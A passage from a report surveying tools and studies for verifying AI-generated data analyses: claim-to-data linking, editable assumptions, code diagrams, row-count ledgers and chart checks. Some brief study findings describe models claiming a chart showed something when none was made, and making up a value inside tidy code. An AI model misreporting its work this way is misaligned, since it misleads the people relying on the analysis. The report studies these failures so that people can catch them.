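A third approach turns the claim itself into a small program. *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* (Bond, Piscitelli and colleagues, 2026) starts from a finished text and its dataset. One agent marks phrases that a program could compute, such as "52.80%", "the lowest" or "growing". When the author selects a phrase, a second agent writes an expression for it in Fluid, a programming language that tracks which data each result depends on. The software runs the expression and compares the output with the original words. If they differ, the agent tries again. If they still differ, the author can accept the computed words, since the original claim may have been wrong. The author then hovers over the phrase to see the data it depends on highlighted, and approves or rejects the link.

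In one example, Fluid highlights the accuracy figures compared in the phrase "does not further improve". If someone changes those figures, the phrase becomes "further improves". Fluid bases the highlighting on its own tracking, so the model cannot cite one cell while using another.

The agent can still write the wrong expression, and checking that the output matches the original words is a weak test of whether the expression is right. To reproduce the "5" in "customers returned 5 items", an agent could count all the rows of the November table, which happens to contain five orders, and the output would match. Bond and colleagues looked for such coincidences by changing the data and running the expressions again. Of 300 test runs, 121 had at least one error of this kind. In one case, the expression fetched the training time of "LSTM2" when the sentence was about "LSTM". They used these tests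 only for their evaluation, but a tool could run them before it shows a link to anyone.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, produced a correct expression in 74.9% of cases when it could see the words it had to reproduce and in 57.1% when it couldn't. It was correct for 97% of the phrases about a highest or lowest value, 20% of those about differences, and none of those about rankings. Current models would probably do much better on rankings and differences, which are not difficult to program. The coincidences are a more lasting problem because they arise partly from the test.

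### Checking finished text against the data

The three techniques so far need cooperation from the agent or the author. For text that already exists, a system can try to recompute every claim. *The Data Says Otherwise* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes Aletheia, an early system that does this with a language model, built for journalists and editors. It finds the sentences that make claims about data, splits compound ones, replaces pronouns with names and fills in missing context. The model then turns each claim into a specification. "The average IMDB score for horror movies released in 2020 is 6.7" becomes a measure (the score), an operation (the average), two filters (horror and 2020) and a claimed value (6.7). Ordinary software does the calculation, compares the result with the claimed value and marks the claim as accurate, inaccurate or unverifiable.

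The weak point is the specification. GPT-4 got it completely right for 89.5% of 400 test claims, but for only 45% of those about proportions. A proportion needs filters for the part and for the whole, and the model mixed them up or missed one, the same confusion over denominators as in the South African example. Fu and colleagues therefore display the filters and let the user edit them. In their example, an editor checking a claim about basketball players notices that the system has left out the filter for "among all centers" and adds it, and the system checks the claim again. Of their 20 test participants, 19 said that seeing the filters made them more confident that the system had fetched the right data, but this doesn't show whether they caught more errors.

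Law and colleagues offer a similar check for shop data, in which an agent builds a new reference table to check someone else's claims. If the text says that 10% of South African mobile users filled a cart, the system marks the 10% in red and points to the 67.3% that contradicts it. Like Aletheia, this establishes whether the data support one reading of the sentence, but not where the writer got the number. If the first agent took "items" to mean units and the checking agent does the same, both arrive at 5, and the check confirms that number to a seller who wanted to know about products.

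Where the run's own files still exist, a checker can look for the source of a number instead of recomputing it. Searching for the number alone catches few errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that such a search accepts 87–95% of misattributed numbers, because they do appear somewhere in the files. Their checker, which uses no language model, also scores how well the words around the claim fit each place where the number occurs, and compares that with the scores of decoy numbers. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified, but it certified only 23% of all claims. The annotators could also trace 57% or 72% of the claims it had passed over, depending on the sample, so an interface should label such claims "not verified" and never "false". A language model with the same evidence recovered more of the good claims but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

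### What the model can still get wrong

| | Reference table | VeriGraph | Data-linked document | Aletheia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the wrong result | Possible, but the panel shows its steps and filters | Possible, as `bind` accepts any existing variable | Possible if the wrong expression gives the same words | Possible if the model misreads the claim's filters |
| Misreports the right result | Visible when the user compares text and panel | Visible when someone compares sentence and variable | Prevented inside the computed phrase, possible around it | Usually caught, if the specification is right |
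| Uses vague words | Links them to a number, without a threshold | Leaves the wording to the agent | Needs a fixed rule for each word | Applies simple rules to a few types of claim |
| States a cause | No operation tests it | Records the reasoning, which another model judges | Leaves it as plain text | Outside its scope |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that citing the wrong result was the most common error. None of the four techniques rules it out, but they differ in how much effort it takes to notice. Law and colleagues give the example of an agent that says 45% of traffic from people aged 45 to 70 comes through email, when it left out the age filter and 45% is the figure for everyone. In a file of results, that 45% looks like any other number. In a panel that lists the filters, the user still has to notice that the age group is missing, but there are only two or three lines to check.

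In the South African example, the chatbot cites the right cell but misreads it. The reference table counts sessions, or single visits to the shop, while the chatbot writes "users". If some people visited more than once, the share of users differs from the share of sessions, even though the subtraction in the panel is correct either way. Software could automatically evaluate the arithmetic in a tag and compare the result with the printed figure. This would catch a slip such as "over 2,000 times higher" for a ratio of 1,844, but not the wrong noun. Jin and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in `bind`, which guarantees that a sentence has a source but not that the sentence describes it truthfully.

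When wording is vague, there may be no fact to check. "Most customers" can mean more than half of them or just the largest group. Bond and colleagues expect phrases like "significantly higher" and "steadily increasing" to be hard for this reason. A fixed rule makes the wording consistent but can also make it silly. For example, a function that prints "growing" whenever the second number is larger will do so for a rise from 67 to 67.1. For trends, Aletheia compares only the first and last values, so a series that rises, crashes and recovers to slightly above its starting point passes as an increase. The most honest of these options seems to be linking the vague phrase to the number and letting the reader judge, as the reference table does.

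Causal claims are the hardest to tie to evidence. Suppose the model adds that customers returned A-114 because of a defect. The table has no column for reasons, so no cell can support this. The model might leave the sentence untagged, or it might tag the three returned units, which are real but are not evidence of a defect. Tagging them is worse, because the sentence then looks as well supported as those around it. VeriGraph at least requires the model to write down the step from "three units came back" to "the product is defective", so a person or a checking model can object to it. Fu and colleagues explicitly limit Aletheia to checking whether a statement matches the data. They give the example of the claim that unemployment fell between April 2020 and March 2023, which is true, but the comparison starts just after the pandemic had driven unemployment up.

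### Labels for what the data do not support

An interface can mark sentences that have no evidence in the data. In *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?*, Eliza and Rahman (2026) asked three models to describe 102 charts for blind and low-vision readers and to label every claim as "direct" (taken straight from the supplied material), "derived" (calculated or inferred by the model) or "speculative" (drawn from general knowledge). The models produced 1,224 descriptions with nearly 18,000 labels. As one would hope, they labelled more claims speculative in the passages about a chart's significance in the wider world (73.9%) than in the passages about what the chart was and where it came from (13.8%).

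The labels are again the model's own, though, and Eliza and Rahman did not verify them. They did compare the numbers in the "direct" claims with the source material where they could, allowing a small tolerance, and 77.5% matched. A matching number may still belong to the wrong category, and some mismatches aren't errors. For example, two models correctly reported 342 penguins in a chart whose source table has 344 rows, because the chart omits two penguins with missing measurements. Without a record of that filter, a checker would have marked a correct claim as wrong. The label definitions also overlapped, since the instructions allowed "directly calculable" claims under "direct" but put calculations under "derived".

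Software could assign many of these labels from the links. A tag that names a single result marks a claim the model read directly from that result. A tag that contains arithmetic or an `infer` step marks a derived claim, and a sentence with no link gets the third label by default. The agent could still attach an irrelevant tag to the sentence about the defect, so the labels would be no more reliable than the links. But it could no longer call a claim "direct" without naming the result it came from, which the seller could then open and check.

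## Showing the procedure: code, plain-language steps and assumptions

When the seller opens the result behind "five items", the interface has to show how the model got from the table of orders to that number. The code is the most exact account, but many people who ask such questions can't read it. The interface can also add comments to the code, describe the steps in ordinary language, draw them as a diagram, or list the assumptions so the user can change them. Which mistakes are easy to see depends on the form.

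### One analysis in three forms

Here are the three lines from the November example again, with the kind of comments that models usually add:

```python
# Keep the orders placed in November
nov = orders[orders.order_date.dt.month == 11]
# Keep the returned orders
back = nov[nov.order_status == "Returned to Seller"]
# Count the returned items
back.quantity.sum()
```

The code shows exactly what was computed, because it is what the computer ran. A programmer who knows that the seller wants distinct products can tell from `quantity.sum()` that the answer is wrong. The comments don't help someone who can't read code. "Count the returned items" repeats the seller's ambiguous word "items", so it would also fit above a line that counted distinct products.

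In plain language, the same analysis could look like this:

1. Select the orders placed in November.
2. Keep only those with the status "Returned to Seller".
3. Add up the numbers in the quantity column.

Now a seller who knows no Python can see the error, but only because step 3 names the column and the operation. If the model had written "count the returned items" there, the steps would be as unhelpful as the comments. The steps may also be untrue, because a model usually writes them separately from the code and the two can disagree. In the earlier example, the explanation left out trial accounts and the query included them. Law and colleagues avoid this with the fixed descriptions in their reference table.

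A list of assumptions would be different again:

- "Items" means units, so an order for three of the same product counts as three items.
- "Returned to Seller" means that the customer sent back the whole order.
- "November" means every November in the table, whatever the year.

The seller can see directly from the first line what went wrong. The other two lines state choices that the code also makes but that don't appear in the comments or the steps. For example, `dt.month == 11` would include last year's November if the table went back that far. But the model can only list the choices it recognises as choices. If it doesn't recognise that "items" has a second meaning, the list won't include the meaning it used. The list also doesn't show whether the code follows it. A model could state that it counts units and then count rows, and a reader would have to check the code or the data to find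 out.

Raw code is hard to check even for people with some experience. For *WaitGPT*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight people, mostly postgraduate students, who had used ChatGPT for data analysis. Seven found the generated code hard to check, even with comments. One asked ChatGPT to "write code like a freshman" because the code's syntax was too advanced. Another described code whose logic looked "awfully smooth" although the model had made up one of the values.

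The relevant lines can also be far apart. In the online shop example, Gemini's calculation of the 31.3 points was spread over two pieces of code, and a reader has to find both to identify the denominator.

### What current products show

In late 2026, the main chat products lead with the answer, and their documentation treats the code as something that a user looks up.

OpenAI's help page *Extracting insights with ChatGPT data analysis* covers file previews, tables and charts but doesn't mention code. Another, *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, advises users to review the code, outputs and assumptions before relying on a result, and to ask ChatGPT to show its method if the answer depends on that method. Neither page explains where to find the code. According to a guide by the online course company Coursera, it is behind a "View analysis" button at the end of the response.

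Hiding the code affects when people look at it. When Xie and colleagues conducted their interviews in 2024, ChatGPT kept the code collapsed and showed only a percentage while it worked. Seven of the eight people interviewed rarely opened the code during that time and did something else instead. Six did read it afterwards, especially when the result mattered to them.

In Google Sheets, users can see the code and steps behind Gemini's analysis by clicking a "Show code" button and an arrow labelled "Analysis steps", according to Google's help page. When the feature was new, Google (2025) noted that Gemini might answer simpler questions with a spreadsheet formula instead of Python, which many spreadsheet users would find easier to check. If a user asks Gemini to change the spreadsheet itself, for example by deleting rows, it automatically shows a card with the details of the proposed action and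 waits for the user to click "Apply".

Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* says that Claude provides "user-friendly summaries of its actions" as it works and that users can review what it did in its sandbox, the isolated environment where its code runs. Anthropic lists both as protections against malicious instructions hidden in files or websites. They may help someone notice that Claude is accessing the wrong data, but a short summary is unlikely to reveal a wrong denominator. Developers who build their own products on Claude receive each command it ran, followed by the result, so they can decide how much to display.

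Sana, an assistant that companies connect to their own data, shows short messages as it works. According to its help page, users can click these messages to see each step, or click "Done" afterwards to review the work.

A user of these products who doesn't click on anything therefore reads mostly the model's own prose, along with any tables and charts. The documentation may not match the current interfaces, since companies change them often and don't always update the help pages at the same time.

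### Assumptions that people can edit

If a displayed assumption is wrong, the user needs a way to correct it. For *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024) first watched 15 people at a research institute analyse data with ChatGPT and a plug-in that ran its code. The participants wrote 301 prompts, 36 of which corrected an assumption the model had made. Responses averaged 24 lines of code and 134 words of interpretation, and participants lost track of which assumptions had built up over the conversation. Some asked for an undo button.

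Kazemitabaar and colleagues then built two interfaces, both using GPT-4 Turbo. The first, called Phasewise, takes the whole task through three phases:

1. *Assumptions.* The model picks the columns it considers relevant and lists its assumptions about each one, such as its units or format, and about the output. The user can edit these, add or remove columns, and open basic statistics for any column.
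2. *Plan.* The model turns the assumptions into a list of steps in plain language. The user can edit the steps and tick optional ones.
3. *Code.* The model writes a program for the whole task and the system runs it. The user can edit the code and inspect its variables.

For the November question, the first phase might list `order_date`, `order_status` and `quantity`. The seller could remove `quantity` and add `sku` before the model wrote any code.

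The second interface, Stepwise, divides the task into small goals, such as filtering the rows or calculating a total. For each goal, the model lists its assumptions and proposes what to do about them. After the user edits or accepts these, the model writes a few lines of code and the system runs them. Then the model proposes the next goal. Stepwise gives the user more chances to intervene and less to read each time, but the user can't see the upcoming steps, and one participant wanted to know "what it's gonna do next".

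Both interfaces also have a side panel where users can ask about a piece of code or run an extra query on the data without disturbing the main analysis. One participant asked about the function `fillna()` and learned that the code was replacing missing values with the word "Unknown", which wasn't what they wanted.

#### The experiment

Eighteen people who were proficient in Python and regularly analysed data tried both interfaces and an ordinary chat interface. Each person did two tasks with each interface, giving 36 task episodes per interface and 108 in total. The chat interface also listed the model's assumptions, showed the code and let people inspect intermediate variables, but it had no side panel and let them edit only their own prompts. The experiment therefore compared ways of organising and editing a visible procedure, and did not test the effect of making the procedure visible.

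Every task had two problems that the model would get wrong without help. In the task about top-rated Nivea products, the model overlooked the sub-brands and did not clean the ratings column. Kazemitabaar and colleagues ran each task ten times on each interface to confirm that the model failed every time. They explained the relevant columns to the participants and told them they were responsible for finding the AI's mistakes. When a participant said a task was finished, the experimenter checked the solution and gave a hint if a problem remained.

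Participants rated verification as easier in both new interfaces than in chat, although these differences only just met the study's threshold for statistical significance. They also felt more in control and found it easier to intervene when the AI made a mistake, but they felt overwhelmed by the amount of information in Phasewise. Their ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly between the interfaces.

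Yet participants declared a task finished 31 times while a problem remained. They needed 13 hints with chat, 10 with Phasewise and 8 with Stepwise. These differences were not significant (p = 0.606), since differences at least this large would occur about 61% of the time if the three interfaces were equally good. The new interfaces did no better on the other measures. Even with hints, participants failed to finish one task with chat, two with Phasewise and four with Stepwise, and chat was slightly faster on average.

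#### What 18 people can show

The study was too small to tell whether Stepwise helps. The drop from 13 hints to 8 would be worthwhile if it were real. If each hint belongs to a different episode and the episodes are independent, the gap between chat and Stepwise is 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 points in favour of chat to 35 points in favour of Stepwise. The episodes are not quite independent, because each person did two per interface. A study of independent episodes would need about 160 per interface to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 14 points.

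The study shows that capable people miss errors even under favourable conditions. The 18 participants knew Python, expected mistakes, had help with the columns and could see the code, but they still missed problems when using each interface, including Stepwise. The study also shows that people finding it easier to check an analysis is not enough to establish that they check it better. Participants' answers about ease and control differed significantly between interfaces, but their need for hints did not.

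Every analysis in the study was faulty, so a person who distrusted everything would have done well. The study therefore can't show whether the new interfaces also lead people to doubt or "correct" work that was right.

#### Edits that get lost

Editing also caused problems. When participants changed something early in the analysis, the system regenerated everything after it and discarded any edits they had made there, so some participants avoided early edits. The model also sometimes wrote code that didn't follow an edited assumption. This is worse than having no editable assumptions, because the screen then shows a correction that the code doesn't implement. Highlighting the lines that changed after each edit could reduce this risk. If the seller replaced "units" with "products" and no lines were highlighted, the seller would know to check the code.

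Still, there is some reason to prefer editable assumptions to fixed ones. One participant said that with the fixed list in the chat interface they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". But others preferred chat because they could predict what a prompt would do, and one struggled to understand how a changed assumption would affect the output.

### Drawing the code as a diagram

A diagram can spare people the syntax without relying on a description by the model. WaitGPT, the system that Xie and colleagues built after their interviews, creates one from the code while the model is still writing it. (The name is meant as an interruption: "Wait, GPT, there is something wrong.") It works as follows:

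1. Ordinary software parses the code and picks out the operations it recognises, such as filtering, sorting, grouping or merging tables.
2. It splits combined operations into separate statements and adds instructions that print the size and column names of each table.
3. The system runs the statements one at a time. After each one, it adds the operation to the diagram, along with any new table or result. Small grids move along the connecting lines, and their height roughly indicates the number of rows.
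4. The user can click on an operation to see its table, change its settings, or ask the model about that operation alone. After a change, the system reruns the code without having the model rewrite all of it.

A diagram of the November analysis would contain roughly this:

```text
orders (5 rows)
  → filter: month = 11                      → nov (4 rows)
  → filter: status = "Returned to Seller"   → back (2 rows)
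  → sum: quantity                           → 5
```

The seller can find the error in the last line, as in a well-written list of steps. But here the line comes from the code, so it can't describe an operation that didn't run. The row counts can reveal other mistakes. In Xie and colleagues' own example, a lecturer merges a table of students with a table of their scores, sees that rows have disappeared, and changes the merge to match on student IDs.

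However, a diagram can leave things out. If the model writes its own small function to transform a column, WaitGPT shows only the label "lambda function" (Python's term for a function without a name), which hides any error inside the function. The system also handles only Python with a few common libraries and doesn't represent loops. Drawing SQL this way would be harder, because a database doesn't carry out the parts of a query in the order they're written.

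#### What the diagram changed

Xie and colleagues tested WaitGPT by asking 12 postgraduate students to judge whether the model's code for each of ten analyses was free of errors. Six of the analyses were wrong. Each student judged five analyses with the diagram and the other five with a version that had only commented code, so six students judged each analysis in each version.

The students found the work much less mentally demanding with the diagram, and ten of the 12 said they were more confident that the results were correct. Their judgments improved less. Across all the tasks, they were right in 48 of 60 cases with the diagram and 44 of 60 without it. On the six faulty analyses, the figures were 24 of 36 and 21 of 36, respectively.

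That difference of three comes entirely from one task, in which the model had sorted numbers stored as text, which puts 1,000 before 200. Five of six students judged this analysis correctly with the diagram and two of six without it. Xie and colleagues attribute this to how easily the students could open the data tables from the diagram, so seeing the data may have helped more than seeing the procedure. On the other five faulty analyses, 19 of 30 judgments were correct with the diagram and 19 of 30 without it.

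The diagram did slightly worse than code on a task about the ten highest-paid current employees, where the model had failed to exclude people on leave. Four of six students judged it correctly with the diagram and five of six with code. A difference of one student is too small to support a conclusion, but a missing filter is probably as easy to overlook in a diagram as in code.

One student said the model's "pretty code" made them less careful about logical errors. A tidy diagram could have the same effect. In one study, confidence rose more clearly than accuracy, which gives some reason to worry about this.

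#### Later systems

More recent systems take up this idea. In BobFlow (2026), Bai, Huang and Li have the person and the agent work from a shared diagram of how data moves through the analysis. They argue that chat hides the intermediate steps, while scripts show them with too much low-level detail. Flowco, an earlier system, similarly has people build an analysis as a graph of connected steps. ViseGPT automatically tests the generated code and shows the results as bars along a timeline, so that users can see where an error arose.

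For a long analysis, a diagram with one box per operation would soon become too large to read. *AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead draws a timeline of the agent's plans and findings, with lines linking each one to the data columns it involves. The code and its output appear in a separate panel when the user selects a finding. Participants gave AdaLens a high mean usability score of 87.08 out of 100, but this measures how easy they found the system to use, not whether they noticed mistakes.

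### Code that leaves something to inspect

All of these displays depend on how the model writes its code. Kazemitabaar and colleagues found that people sometimes opened the variable inspector and saw nothing useful, because the code had either overwritten each table with the next, so only the last version remained, or computed the final result in a single step. One participant who saw such code said, "I guess I would need to trust in this case."

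The November code could easily have had both faults:

```python
orders = orders[orders.order_date.dt.month == 11]
orders.query("order_status == 'Returned to Seller'").quantity.sum()
```

This prints 5, like the original. But the first line replaces the full table with the November orders, so the seller can no longer compare the two. The second line is a *chained call*, in which each operation passes its output directly to the next. It selects the returned orders and adds up their quantities without storing the selected rows in a variable, so an inspector that lists variables can't show them.

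Overwriting can also cause new errors. ChatGPT runs its Python in a notebook that keeps variables from one piece of code to the next. If the seller then asked about October, `orders` would no longer contain October rows. Unless the model reloaded the file or noticed the problem, it would report that no October orders came back, when one did.

The following version gives the same answer and keeps every stage:

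```python
november_orders = orders[orders.order_date.dt.month == 11]
returned_orders = november_orders[
    november_orders.order_status == "Returned to Seller"]
returned_units = returned_orders.quantity.sum()
```

After the code has run, the inspector can show the original five orders, the four from November, the two returned ones and the result. The name `returned_units` also shows how the model interpreted "items", which the bare `sum()` in the earlier versions did not.

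The simplest way to get such code is to ask for it. A product can include standing instructions for the model to write one operation per line, give each table a new name and leave the original data unchanged. Some participants in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study made similar requests themselves by editing the plan. One added a step to display a few of the groups in the data so they could be checked by hand, and another asked for extra columns next to the final result. Models don't always follow instructions, so software can do part of the work too. WaitGPT separates chained calls before it runs them, and a system that saves a copy of each table after every statement can recover a table that the code later overwrites.

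## Showing the data behind a result

If the code keeps every intermediate table, the interface can display them, but nobody can read 200,000 rows. Someone checking an analysis mostly needs a few facts about the data at each step, and different facts expose different mistakes.

### Facts about the data and the mistakes they expose

| What the interface shows | Mistake it can expose | Example |
|---|---|---|
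| What one row stands for, and each column's meaning and unit | Misread column, mixed units | `quantity` counts units, `sku` identifies a product |
| Filters in force | Missing or wrong filter | The list has no line for November |
| Numerator and denominator | Percentage of the wrong group | 2 of all 5 orders, not 2 of November's 4 |
| Row counts before and after each step | Lost or repeated rows | A join turns four orders into five rows |
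| Missing values and how the code treated them | Records silently left out | An average covers only half the customers |
| Distribution of each column's values | Placeholders, impossible values | Several temperatures of 9999.99 |
| Sample rows | Misread formats, shifted columns | A postcode sits in the date column |
| The rows behind one number | Wrong records included | October's return appears among November's |

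Units need to be defined because readers often can't tell them from the values. *RADAR* (2025), a benchmark on imperfect tables, includes columns that mix "22 lbs", "22 pounds" and a bare 22. Software can convert the first two, but someone has to establish the unit of the third.

*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* proposes that the agent record its filters and denominator in a fixed form before it writes the query. If the question is which region had the highest revenue per active customer last quarter, the form lists the filters (active customers, no trial accounts, last quarter), the numerator (total revenue) and the denominator (the number of distinct customers). A manager who knows no SQL could compare these entries with the question. But the form doesn't guarantee a sound query. In a test of Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 database questions, 11 of the 24 correct answers with the form came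 from queries that failed the paper's checks, compared with 11 of 20 without it. A query with a missing filter can still return the right number on current data, so the filters are worth showing even when the result looks right.

Missing values can change a percentage even when the code stays the same. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026), an audit of one AI pipeline, includes a set of 8,843 records, of which 448 have no duration. Among the 8,395 records with a duration, 7,936 (94.53%) lasted 30 seconds or less. If all 448 missing durations were over 30 seconds, the share of all records would be 89.74%, and if none were, it would be 94.81%. An interface could print "94.5% of the 8,395 records with a duration; 448 have none" so that readers can decide whether the missing durations matter.

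Some missing values are recorded as ordinary numbers, so a count of empty cells doesn't include them. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) sorts 35 types of error and describes this type as underexplored. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, Khurana (2026) traces 18 failures on a 105-task benchmark to placeholders such as 9999.99 that the code had treated as measurements. One such value among 99 readings of 2 raises the average from 2 to about 102. A chart of the column's distribution would show the placeholder far to the right of the other values.

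### A ledger of row counts

Suppose a shop has four orders worth 100, 200, 300 and 400. The customer paid for the last one in two instalments, so the payments table has five rows. The shop's owner asks for the total value of all paid orders, and the model writes:

```python
paid = orders.merge(payments, on="order_id")
paid.order_value.sum()
```

The code looks ordinary. It matches each order with its payments and adds up the order values. But the joined table contains the last order twice:

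| order_id | order_value | payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 300 | 300 |
| 4 | 400 | 250 |
| 4 | 400 | 150 |

The program therefore prints 1,400, when the orders are worth 1,000. With five rows, the owner could spot the repetition by reading the table. With 50,000, a ledger would be more useful:

| Step | Rows | Distinct orders | Sum of order values |
|---|---|---|---|
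| Load orders | 4 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Load payments | 5 | 4 | – |
| Join them | 5 | 4 | 1,400 |

The join has produced five rows from four orders, and the sum rises at the same step. The mistake is to add up a value that belongs to an order in a table where each row is a payment. Adding up the `payment` column of the same table gives the correct total of 1,000, so the extra row isn't a mistake in itself. A checker therefore needs to know what each row represents.

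Google Cloud's *Understanding symmetric aggregates* gives an example of the same fault, in which three orders worth $124.84 appear to be worth $223.44 after being joined to their six items. Looker, Google's business reporting product, avoids this by counting each order's total once, but only if an analyst has told it which column identifies an order. In Python, the model can add `validate="one_to_one"` to the join, which stops the program with an error if an order appears twice. This check is optional, according to the documentation of pandas, the library used in these examples.

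When a join both loses and repeats rows, the row count can stay the same and hide the fault. If the first customer has not paid, order 1 drops out of the join and order 4 still appears twice. The table has four rows before and after the join, but the sum is 1,300, while the paid orders are worth 900. The only sign of this in the ledger is the number of distinct orders, which falls from four to three.

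A checker also needs something to compare a count with. In one case in *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for data agents, an agent left out two required data sources and analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838. A checker can't tell that 9,073 is too low without knowing roughly how many records there should be.

Software can also check the counts. Khurana's system warns when a step removes at least 30% of the rows, increases them by at least 500%, or raises the share of missing values by at least 20 percentage points. In one task, the code treated the first line of measurements in each file as column names and then joined the files on the wrong columns. The result had 260 times too many rows. Python raised no error, but the system flagged the problem without another call to a language model.

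The same thresholds would miss the instalments, because five rows are only 25% more than four. They would also flag the correct filter in the November example, because it keeps only two of four orders. A better check is to state beforehand what should happen to the row count. In Khurana's system, a language model does this for each step by choosing "same", "less", "greater" or "any". This check would have caught the instalments if the model had chosen "same".

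Other mistakes don't change the counts. *Cost-Aware Optimization for Agentic Query Execution* (2026) examined 52 failures from a run of 80 queries. In 16, the final table had missing, extra, repeated or wrongly selected rows. In 15, the rows were right but ordinary code computed wrong values, as with the 1,400. In another 17, a language model supplied wrong values during the query, which a ledger would not reveal. The remaining four were timeouts and similar breakdowns.

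### ColDeco: splitting a formula into columns

A ledger suits steps that add or remove rows. When a model fills a new column, the row count stays the same, and the checker needs to see how the values were produced. *COLDECO* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) presents an Excel add-in for this. It was an early tool for people who check AI-generated code without reading it, and it used OpenAI's Codex model, since retired.

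In their example, an analyst asks for a column with people's initials. The generated code takes the first letter of the first, middle and last names and joins them. It works for nine of the 11 people in the table. The other two have no middle name, and because joining text to a missing value gives a missing value, their initials are blank. ColDeco offers two ways to find this:

- *Helper columns* split the formula into steps. The analyst clicks "Expand" and gets one column with the first two initials and another with the last. The first of these is empty for two people. Expanding it again shows that the letter of the middle name is what's missing.
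- *Summary rows* pick out one example of each kind of case. The software labels every value, including those in the helper columns, by simple properties such as whether it is missing or positive. It groups rows with the same labels and shows one row from each group with the group's size. Here there are two groups, of nine rows and two.

Summary rows are useful in a long table because a fault that affects two rows in 10,000 still gets its own line. But they only reveal faults that the labels distinguish, so a wrong price that is still positive would be grouped with the correct ones.

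Ferdowsi and colleagues tested ColDeco with 24 spreadsheet users, 18 of them at least moderately experienced programmers. Each person judged four generated columns, two with helper columns available and two without, and had up to seven minutes per task. Summary rows and plain-language descriptions were always available.

On the two simple tasks, 43 of 48 judgments were right. On the two complex ones, 20 were right, 12 were wrong, and 16 weren't finished in time. But the model's output was correct on both simple tasks and faulty on both complex ones, so someone who approved everything would have had a perfect score on the simple tasks. We therefore can't tell from this study whether people did worse on the complex tasks because they were harder or because people tended to accept what the model produced.

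Helper columns did not measurably improve the judgments. On one complex task, which classified TV shows by popularity and votes, two of 12 people were right with them and seven of 12 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ferdowsi and colleagues suspect that the interaction was too laborious, because people had to expand the formula four times to reach the fault. Participants rated helper columns 4.5 out of 5 on average for seeing the values, and one called the feature a "show-your-work button". Several did not understand the summary rows and wanted the tool to explain how the groups differed. Every participant had some version of ColDeco, so the study doesn't show whether the tool is better than an ordinary spreadsheet.

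### OpenAI's in-house agent

OpenAI's internal data agent faces the same problems with far more data. As Xu and colleagues described it in January 2026, the company's data platform holds over 600 petabytes and has more than 3,500 internal users. They name three silent failures:

- *Many-to-many joins.* Both tables contain repeated keys, and every match is paired with every other. If a customer has three orders and two addresses, joining them by customer gives six rows.
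- *Filter pushdown errors.* A filter pushdown moves a filter to an earlier point in the query so that later steps handle less data. This can change the answer. If someone wants customers whose latest order came back, filtering for returned orders first finds everyone who has ever returned anything.
- *Unhandled nulls.* A null is a missing value. In SQL, a filter for orders whose status is not "Returned" also removes orders with no status at all.

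The agent receives six layers of context to help it avoid such mistakes: column names and past queries, descriptions written by experts, the code that produces each table, company documents, saved corrections, and live queries that inspect the data. The code helps because similar tables can differ in ways that aren't clear from their columns. For example, one employee complained that some tables include logged-out users and others don't.

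Company documents can contain explanations that are missing from the data. When a user asked why use of a feature had dipped in December, the agent answered that a logging fault had caused the system to undercount use since 13 November 2025. A checker could have inspected every row and filter without finding the fault, because the missing events were never in the table.

The user sees a summary of the agent's assumptions and steps beside each answer, with links to the results of the queries it ran. Users may lack the context to judge these raw results, so it would also help to show the descriptions and known faults of at least the tables that the answer uses.

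This is the developer's description of its own tool. Xu and colleagues say they compare the agent's queries with reference queries written by people, but they give no error rate and no evidence on whether staff open the links or find mistakes through them. *Explainability & Trust*, a page by the developers of a report-writing system, describes putting every finding in a notebook that readers can run, with the cleaning steps, queries and chart choices. It reports no test with users either.

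### Charts as evidence

A chart can show a checker problems that a total doesn't show. *Exploratory Visual Analysis for Increasing Data Readiness in Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024) recommends looking at how often each value occurs and at the range of the axis, which can reveal a broken sensor or a wrong category. For example, a bar chart of return reasons may have separate bars for "Damaged" and "damaged", or a line chart of daily sales may fall to zero in a week when the shop was open.

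But a chart drawn from a faulty table repeats the fault. If the model plots total order value from the joined table above, the bar reaches 1,400 and matches the sentence beside it. This match doesn't confirm the total, because both use the same table. A chart with one bar per order could help here, since the fourth bar would reach 800 and an owner who remembers an order for 400 might notice. A safer option is for ordinary software to draw a second chart from the original orders table before any of the model's code runs.

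Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Visualizing*, point out that a generated chart is both the output a person has to judge and the evidence for judging it. They watched 20 people without training in data science or visualisation use ChatGPT to analyse data on films or cars. Across the 60 sessions, ChatGPT sometimes used sums, averages or medians and did not always disclose which. A film investor could draw opposite conclusions from a sum and an average, because a genre with many mediocre films can have the highest total profit but a low average. The axis label should therefore name the operation, and each bar should show how many rows it represents. ChatGPT also sometimes described what "the chart shows" when it had not made a chart.

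A chart can be wrong even when its numbers are right. *RealChart2Code* (2026) found that when commercial models such as Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1 failed at writing chart code, they mostly got the layout right but put data series on the wrong axes or gave them the wrong visual properties. These models are about a year old, but a checker still needs the values behind a chart to detect a swapped series.

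Cleaning the data can remove the visible sign of a problem. *Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization* (Kashireddy, Fariha and Jasim, 2026) planted five faults in 100 records of emergency calls and tested whether four models could find and repair them. All four noticed a missing value, but without hints, only GPT-5 both found and repaired a call whose two timestamps were an hour apart. When one postcode was malformed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted the whole row, although a second agent flagged the deletion. Each fault was tested only once, so this is weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes. But it shows why a chart needs a list of deleted rows and changed cells beside it, since a bad repair makes the chart look tidier.

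*Data Guards* (2024) cites research in which people who approached a dataset with a specific hypothesis were less likely to notice dramatic faults in it. Someone who asks a model a question usually has an answer in mind, so they may not look closely at a chart that confirms it. The paper also cites evidence that how a chart treats missing values, for example by leaving a gap or filling in an estimate, affects how reliable people think the data are.

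### Data too large or too private to show

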